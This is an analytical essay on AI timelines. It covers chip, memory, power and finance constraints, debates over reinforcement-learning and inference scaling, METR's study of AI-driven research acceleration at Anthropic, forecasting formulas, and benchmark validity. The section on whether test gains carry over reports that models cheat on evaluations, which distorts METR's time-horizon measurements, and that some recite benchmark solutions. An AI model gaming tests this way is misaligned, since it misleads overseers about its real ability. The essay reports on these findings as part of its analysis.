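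Memory is harder to divert to AI. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is rising towards four. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) relayed a projection that AI would use nearly a fifth of the world's supply of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Most DRAM would still go to other uses, but Chiam and colleagues calculate that even halving shipments of consumer devices would free memory equal to only about 14% of total demand.

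Electricity has been less of a constraint than many people expected. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that the companies building data centres told him they had started planning for power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were the bottleneck. Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. But power would eventually become a problem if capacity kept growing exponentially. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. Four more years of tripling would bring it to 154 gigawatts, enough for about 120 million homes.

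Lenders have also financed more than sceptics might have guessed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, guaranteed much of the debt. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed loans. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

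That conclusion covers the next few years, but whether the trillions needed around 2030 will be available is still an open question. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further growth would depend more on borrowing or reserves. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, predicts that investors facing uncertain returns will wait to see what each generation of AI earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to complete, which slows growth further.

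### Ord's case that the recent gains were expensive

Toby Ord argues that companies are getting less for the compute they spend on reasoning models than the headline results suggest. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier Claude model on which Anthropic had probably based it. Part of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, and part from the much longer chains of thought that it made useful. To separate the two, Ord estimated how well the reasoning model would have done if it had written no more than its predecessor. The gains, in percentage points, were:

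| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH test, the reasoning model wrote up to 30 times as much. A company pays for training once, but for thinking every time someone uses the model. 80,000 Hours concludes that the jump was partly a one-off. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but there aren't enough chips in the world to give every ordinary question ten or a hundred minutes.

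Companies could instead spend more on reinforcement learning, but Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, finds that it gives poor returns. When OpenAI launched o1, it published two graphs of the model's scores on a mathematics test. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much thinking, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. The second gain is about half the first, so matching a 100-fold increase in thinking takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Ord combines this with earlier estimates of how thinking time compares with pre-training, and concludes that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute, would need roughly a million times as much reinforcement learning.

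Scaling up reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because companies had been doing so little of it. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training bill by only 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord thought companies might manage one or two more 10-fold or 100-fold increases, after which cheap growth would be over.

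### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely through longer outputs, but disputes how long the extra expense lasts. Ord looked at the cost of the best models when they were new, but the cost of reaching a *given* level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, as chips improve and companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (word fragments) to score 27% on the difficult FrontierMath test. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

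At the fastest of these rates, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch admits that the trend may overstate the abilities of smaller models, which do especially well on benchmarks and can be brittle elsewhere. Later data on computing capacity are consistent with Epoch's reply. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

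Cheaper AI reasoning mainly helps existing abilities spread. Ord's point about cost still applies to the most capable model at any moment, which is the one that matters for reaching a new milestone first. But a laboratory might pay $50,000 for a result that few customers would buy at that price, so a high cost could delay widespread use by a year or two without delaying the milestone.

Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original graphs, there are few data points, and the models are old. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, a better reinforcement-learning algorithm more than doubled the slope. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would make reinforcement learning as effective as thinking time and reduce the millionfold increase to a thousandfold. That would still be very expensive, but better algorithms could plausibly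 provide a good part of the increase.

Several AI researchers make a different objection, which 80,000 Hours added to its account in February 2026. They say that reinforcement learning raises the limit on what a model can do, however long it thinks. Older models almost always failed at software tasks that take people more than perhaps ten minutes, even when given more time to think. Newer models often complete tasks that take people hours. If more thinking would not have let the older models do these tasks, comparing the cost of training with the cost of thinking leaves out much of the benefit of training. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible, but adds that these tasks often need more steps, so running costs rise as well.

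### Data and the search for something new to scale

Whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities also affects how much a shortage of data would matter. *Slowdown After 2028* expects the natural text used for pre-training to run out at around the same time as the funding. Reinforcement learning needs less text, because the model learns from its own attempts. But the post points to signs that current methods mostly draw out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. If so, the shortage of text would eventually limit reinforcement learning too. If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, companies need varied problems with checkable answers more than they need text. How far skills learned on such problems carry over to other work is also disputed.

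The most general reply to predictions of a slowdown is that AI companies have met diminishing returns before and each time found something else to scale. According to 80,000 Hours, companies first scaled up pre-training, then training from human feedback to make models more helpful, and then thinking time and reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gains from each eventually tapered off, while overall progress continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd reported that pre-training, reinforcement learning, thinking time and the software that lets models act as agents were all still delivering improvements.

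A few past successes don't guarantee another, and it isn't clear that the progress of early 2026 came from a new method. 80,000 Hours thought it more likely that many small improvements had compounded, including better training data and more efficient reinforcement learning. A new method could still postpone a slowdown, as reinforcement learning did, by starting at such a small scale that companies could expand it many times before the cost became noticeable. But it would need the same chips, so it would face the same supply limits unless it used them far more efficiently.

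## Can AI speed up its own development?

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips, and AI now does part of the researchers' work. This creates a feedback loop in which AI helps build a better model sooner, and that model speeds up work on the next one even more. If the loop is strong, forecasters who only extend past trends will predict dates that are too late. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI designs and builds its successors without human help. A weaker loop, with people still directing the work, could also bring dates forward by years.

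### Faster coding, faster research and faster progress

Claims about how much AI speeds up AI research often mix up how fast people write code, how much research they get done, and how fast the resulting models improve. A large gain in coding speed can lead to only a small gain in how fast models improve.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and the rest takes as long as before. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, then for the whole job

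speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes coding ten times faster. The researcher then does about 1.8 times as much work, since 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to

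(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If compute stays the same, 1.8 times as much labour produces 1.8^0.55, or about 1.4, times as much progress. Making coding ten times faster therefore increases progress by about 40%.

Figures for Anthropic show a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet the best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

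### METR's study of Anthropic

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, headcount and AI use.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range is their judgement, not a statistical confidence interval.

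The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the results of METR's other analyses:

| Measure | Rate compared with the earlier period |
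|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests two reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

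Anthropic had recently published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says this was lower than METR's estimate because it left out the unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Claude Mythos and that its rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. That is much harder to argue when the newer internal models are included.

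METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and the interviews and surveys were consistent with a large contribution from AI. But it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and showed only early signs of doing important work alone.

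METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

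### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the study, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR says it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Because of the removals, outsiders cannot check the part of the study most relevant to predicting further progress.

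Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

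An earlier Anthropic document shows how much redaction can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI below 2x. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was only just below 2x, and the company considered a higher figure than 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

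The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that crossing it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic says it may cross it very soon.

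### From uplift to a date

Uplift is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. In August, three months before METR's study appeared, Lifland and colleagues switched to coding uplift as their preferred basis for forecasting when the automated coder will arrive. They had originally used time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and the uplift it would provide is easier to estimate.

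An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of their model tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now U, the target is V and the doubling time is D, the wait is

D × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the target would be reached in May 2028. If the present uplift were only 1.2, uplift minus 1 would have to grow from 0.2 to 19. That would take 6.6 doublings, or 33 months, and move the date to May 2029.

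The next table gives the wait in months for other starting points. The group treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, and 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April.

| Present uplift | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8.9 | 31 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 23 | 33 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 9 | 13 |

Raising the target has less effect. In a typical run of the full AI Futures Model, the target is about 32, which would add three or four months to Kokotajlo's figure. In the full model, the doubling time can also shorten as AI takes over more of the coding and starts to speed up its own development. The median Kokotajlo published in August was November 2027, about six months earlier than the simple sum implies.

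### How far to trust staff surveys

This calculation relies partly on Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them, and there are good reasons to doubt those estimates. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticised the company's survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR trials had also shown that developers are bad at judging their own speed-ups. METR gave very little weight to the October figure of 12, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and because individual gains aren't the same as gains for the whole company.

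Greenblatt's model gives another reason for doubt. Under the model, if all of Anthropic's research staff were 12 times as productive, progress would be 12^0.55, or 3.9, times as fast even with no extra compute. That is above METR's entire range. Doubling the speed of progress would require staff to be about 3.5 times as productive. So either the staff greatly overestimate their gains, those gains apply to few people or tasks, or compute limits research more than the model assumes.

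The reply is that forecasters need the trend in uplift more than its level. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic researchers gave a median answer in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2 times as productive, and the average answer for Claude Mythos was 4 times. Todd doubts that the gains are this large but accepts that they have grown rapidly. Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument, using answers that rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If employees always exaggerate the extra help by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected, so the trend would be false only if the exaggeration grew over time. Still, the true level affects the starting point, and the table shows that an uplift of 1.2 instead of 4 would delay the automated coder by more than a year.

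### The November revision

METR's study let forecasters start from overall progress, without relying on what employees think of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Roughly, they took 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, which is 0.7, and added it to 1. They stressed that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In Greenblatt's model, speeding up progress that much would take a 2.6-fold uplift in labour.

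Their own model had not expected this. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress so much by November. The group's new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 rests partly on several separate extrapolations:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
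| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because this lowers the model's estimate of the growth rate.

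These changes are large for a single year. In April, AI Futures Project had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, stayed around 2030 until METR's study and is now 2027.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks. Most of them use data from Anthropic, so an error in what the company measured or reported could shift several dates together. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly, and say they reached no firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong. A result that a model gave less than a 4% chance may reflect an error in the model or in the measurement. The result also surprised Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters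 should have changed their minds earlier, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before the study.

### The work that AI can't yet do

Many people who expected capable AI doubted that it would greatly speed up AI progress. In a small pilot survey that METR published in August 2025, eight experts gave a median chance of 20%, and ten superforecasters 8%, that progress would become at least three times as fast as its 2018–2024 average before 2029. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Progress might therefore stay fairly slow even if AI becomes skilled at research, if something else holds research back.

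One candidate is the part of the work that AI doesn't speed up. In the formula for combining speed-ups, this part sets a ceiling of 1 / (1 − p), however fast AI does the rest:

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If researchers must still spend a fifth of their present working time choosing problems, checking results and agreeing on plans, AI can't make them more than five times as productive. To make them 20 times as productive, Kokotajlo's threshold for the automated coder, AI must take over at least 95% of the work.

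Defenders of short timelines reply that the share of the work AI can do isn't fixed. Each new model does some of the work the last one couldn't, so a ceiling calculated for today's models is a poor guide to the ceiling for 2028 models. The formula also implies that gains can arrive late and suddenly. If AI does its share instantly, going from 50% to 80% of the work raises the ceiling on the speedup from 2 to 5, and going from 80% to 95% raises it to 20.

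The evidence is mixed. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. When Anthropic surveyed 18 researchers about Claude Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Anthropic suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would fall if it discussed the answers further with the respondents.

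Many forecasters expected AI to take longest to match humans in research taste. P-Zero Research has tested part of this skill directly, using tasks with checkable results. In its preliminary results, which Lifland and colleagues cited in August, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. His co-author Brendan Halstead reasoned that if human-level research taste was nearer than expected, human-level coding probably was too.

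This is some evidence against the claim that AI can write code but lacks the judgement to direct research. But P-Zero had not yet published the evaluation when Lifland and colleagues cited it, and success on checkable tasks may not carry over to a months-long research programme. With those caveats, the result favours short timelines, because it suggests that the supposedly human skill of research judgement may not be a fixed limit on what AI can do.

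### Experiments need scarce compute

Research ideas are of little use until a company can test them, and even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to share the same chips to do so. In Greenblatt's model with fixed compute, making progress ten times as fast would take 66 times as much research labour. The model also assumes that extra labour can always partly make up for a shortage of compute. If it can't, because each idea needs a test of a certain size, then progress reaches a ceiling.

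Tadepalli argues that compute already accounts for much of what METR credited to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but not in the compute researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, a sensible company will give them about K times as much compute, since each chip is now more useful to them. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with labour supplying 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions leaves 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, so AI's own contribution would be a speed-up of roughly 1.3 or 1.4 instead of 1.7.

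That division depends on how easily Anthropic could get more compute. Tadepalli assumes that extra compute always costs the same, but admits this is probably false, since the company must buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share returns to 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a separate analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't establish how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, which would fit with METR getting a lower figure when it included all developers.

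AI could also ease the compute shortage by getting more from each experiment. If better-chosen experiments let a company learn twice as much from the same chips, that would be like doubling its research compute, which in Greenblatt's model makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. METR saw no evidence that a lack of compute for experiments would block progress in the next 12 months. Tadepalli accepts that finding but attributes it to Anthropic's ability to keep buying more compute.

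The published evidence doesn't show how Anthropic's research compute grew alongside its researchers' productivity, so we can't tell how much credit each deserves. This matters more for the 2030s than for 2027. If the loop depends on adding chips, it will weaken when the leading companies can no longer add them faster than the world's supply grows. Most estimates place that point between 2028 and 2032, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would arrive before it.

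### Do better ideas get harder to find?

The easiest improvements usually come first, so each further gain tends to need more research than the last. AI can speed up research without causing a lasting acceleration if the difficulty grows faster than AI's contribution.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the ability of its models. The better models let it do research 1.5 times as fast, but the next doubling requires 1.3 times as much research. That doubling therefore takes 12 × 1.3 / 1.5, or 10.4 months. If the same pattern continues, the two after that take 9.0 and 7.8 months, so progress accelerates. If each doubling instead requires 1.8 times as much research as the last, the next three take 14.4, 17.3 and 20.7 months. Progress then slows down, although AI still helps, since each doubling would take even longer without it.

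METR had thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, partly because of diminishing returns. It expected the company to need a remarkable increase in some other input to overcome them. After the study, METR reported no sign of strong diminishing returns and saw a significant risk of even faster progress. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

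A year of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that research effort grew faster that year than the difficulty of finding improvements. It doesn't show whether AI's help will keep growing faster than that difficulty, or how much of the effort came from extra chips. The next year should provide a better test. If AI's help is compounding, Anthropic's index should rise faster in the 12 months after October 2026 than in the 12 months before, even if compute for training and experiments doesn't grow any faster.

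## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on well-specified tasks, and most other evidence of rapid progress comes from similar tasks. The strongest technical argument for longer timelines is that these tasks are a poor guide to other intellectual work. AI companies train and test their models on problems with quick, checkable answers. Most valuable work has vaguer goals, slower feedback and much unwritten background knowledge. If skill on checkable problems carries over poorly to such work, models could keep setting test records without being able to replace the people who do it.

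Gains on tests may not carry over to real work, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check each attempt quickly, as in mathematics and programming. A company that picks a research direction may wait a year to learn whether it chose well, and even then can't be sure that the choice caused the result. A model can therefore get far more practice at writing code than at deciding which projects to pursue.

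Tests have the same bias. Timothy B. Lee of *Understanding AI* notes that most benchmarks, including METR's, use well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks. Witkin quotes METR's own list of how its original tasks differ from real ones: none involved working with or competing against another agent, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. A METR staff note from January 2026 adds that benchmark designers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. This leaves out work that seems likely to take models longer to master. The same note reports that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision.

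Results from 2025 suggested that reasoning skill spread only weakly to tasks unlike those used in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad-style problems in FrontierScience, a set of science questions released that December, but only 25% on its open-ended research tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. The research tasks may have been harder, so the gap doesn't show how much the lack of checkable answers lowered the score, and GPT-5.2 is now a year old.

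Some gains on tests aren't gains in ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, then the standard coding benchmark. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI's audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems it examined, and that leading models could recite the original solutions or problem details for some tasks. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July because about 30% of the tasks in it were also broken. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% over the previous eight months.

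Models also cheat on tests. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

### Tests of judgement

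In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that rely on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A design can apparently meet METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use.

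In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tests in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. This kind of test measures models against other people's ratings, so part of a model's shortfall could reflect disagreement about philosophy instead of poor judgement.

These results fit the argument for longer timelines, but they don't show how far behind AI's judgement is. Moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it within a year is substantial progress on work that can't be graded automatically, though two rough labels aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to stay hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, was not surprised that models fell short and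 said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

Data from inside AI companies avoid some of the problems with benchmarks, because employees need the work done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's use of coding agents, estimates how often they complete research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
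|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Whether work can be checked doesn't alone explain these differences, because agents did worst at serving code, much of which a company can test automatically. That code may depend on knowledge of a large and unusual system, or those tasks may have been longer.

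OpenAI stresses that people are still central to its research, but researchers clearly value the agents. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best agents for three months. When a separate question asked about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that gave up 40% of its staff would break even only if agents made the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive.

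### Naam's case against the graphs

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to object to METR's graph. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Naam compares these figures with the 80% time horizons that the models' scores on capability indexes would imply on METR's tasks, which are about six hours for Google (41 times longer) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times longer).

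The two sets of tasks aren't fully comparable. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Naam acknowledges this and says the gaps are much larger than tenfold. But if the full tenfold difference applied, the remaining gaps would be only about threefold and fourfold, or roughly two doublings each. Naam also estimates the benchmark side of the comparison, using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so an error in the rule would change the gap.

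Naam also claims that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the graphs predict. We can roughly check this using OpenAI's published percentages. Its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, but the length of task they could do didn't necessarily double too. To estimate the growth in length, we can fit METR's curve to the two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two ranges.

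In March, the odds of success were 0.30 (0.23/0.77) on a 2.8-hour task and 0.15 on a 5.7-hour task, so doubling the length halved the odds. By this rule, the odds would be even on a task of 2.8 × 0.30 hours, or 51 minutes, which is the 50% time horizon. The same method gives the other figures below. The last two rows give the figures if a tenth of the tasks were impossible for any model and success is measured on the rest.

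| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | late 2030 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | late 2046 |
| 50%, without impossible tasks | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.4 months | early 2030 |
| 80%, without impossible tasks | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | early 2036 |

The results support each side in part. At 50% success, agents are improving faster than METR's old seven-month trend but slower than its recent one. Starting from OpenAI's much shorter horizon would delay the working-year milestone from mid-2028 to about 2030, which is still a short timeline. At 80%, progress is much slower, as Naam says, and the dates are late enough to support long timelines. But the 80% figures are much less certain, because they lie well below two hours, where these data begin, and depend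 heavily on how many tasks were impossible. Seven months of growth is a weak basis for projecting even four years ahead, so none of these dates should be read as a forecast.

Whether a 50% or 80% success rate matters more depends on whether someone can recognise a good result. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. With an automatic check, a company could keep a successful attempt and discard the rest. Without one, a person must examine all four and may not be able to tell which is right. Retrying helps less when a model fails the same task every time, as METR found GPT-5 often did.

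### Trials with working developers

A company could also measure usefulness by comparing how fast people work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did this for METR. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature software projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

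In a trial on large software projects that they already knew well, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 40%). One of the projects was jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial showed that AI can do well on tests without making experts faster at familiar work, and that experts can be wrong about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. But the trial used tools from February to June 2025, so it doesn't measure how much today's agents help.

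METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. *AI coding tools and productivity*, an online review of the research, says METR recruited 57 developers and paid them $50 an hour instead of $150. In February 2026 METR announced that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part if they had to do some work without AI. If those developers gained most from AI, their absence made it look less helpful than it was. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which METR said made time harder to interpret as a measure of work.

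Posts online nevertheless presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) calls this a misreading. METR concluded that developers were probably sped up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but that its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree, *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but after the 2025 trial, their preference can't substitute for measuring its effect on their productivity.

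### Learning on the job

Even a model that can do many tasks on its first day may not improve with practice as an employee does. An employee learns from mistakes, picks up how an organisation works and may become far more useful after six months. Developers normally fix a model's internal settings when they finish training it, so the model can use notes and corrections while it works but doesn't build lasting skill from them. AI researchers call the missing ability continual learning. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, called its absence a huge bottleneck.

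In a summary reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel argues that large companies haven't transformed their work with AI because models don't keep learning on the job, rather than because management is stodgy. Mowshowitz found in his own use that once the technology was ready and he had worked out how to make AI do something, the problem stayed solved. That helps with tasks that recur in much the same form, but less with a job whose demands keep changing.

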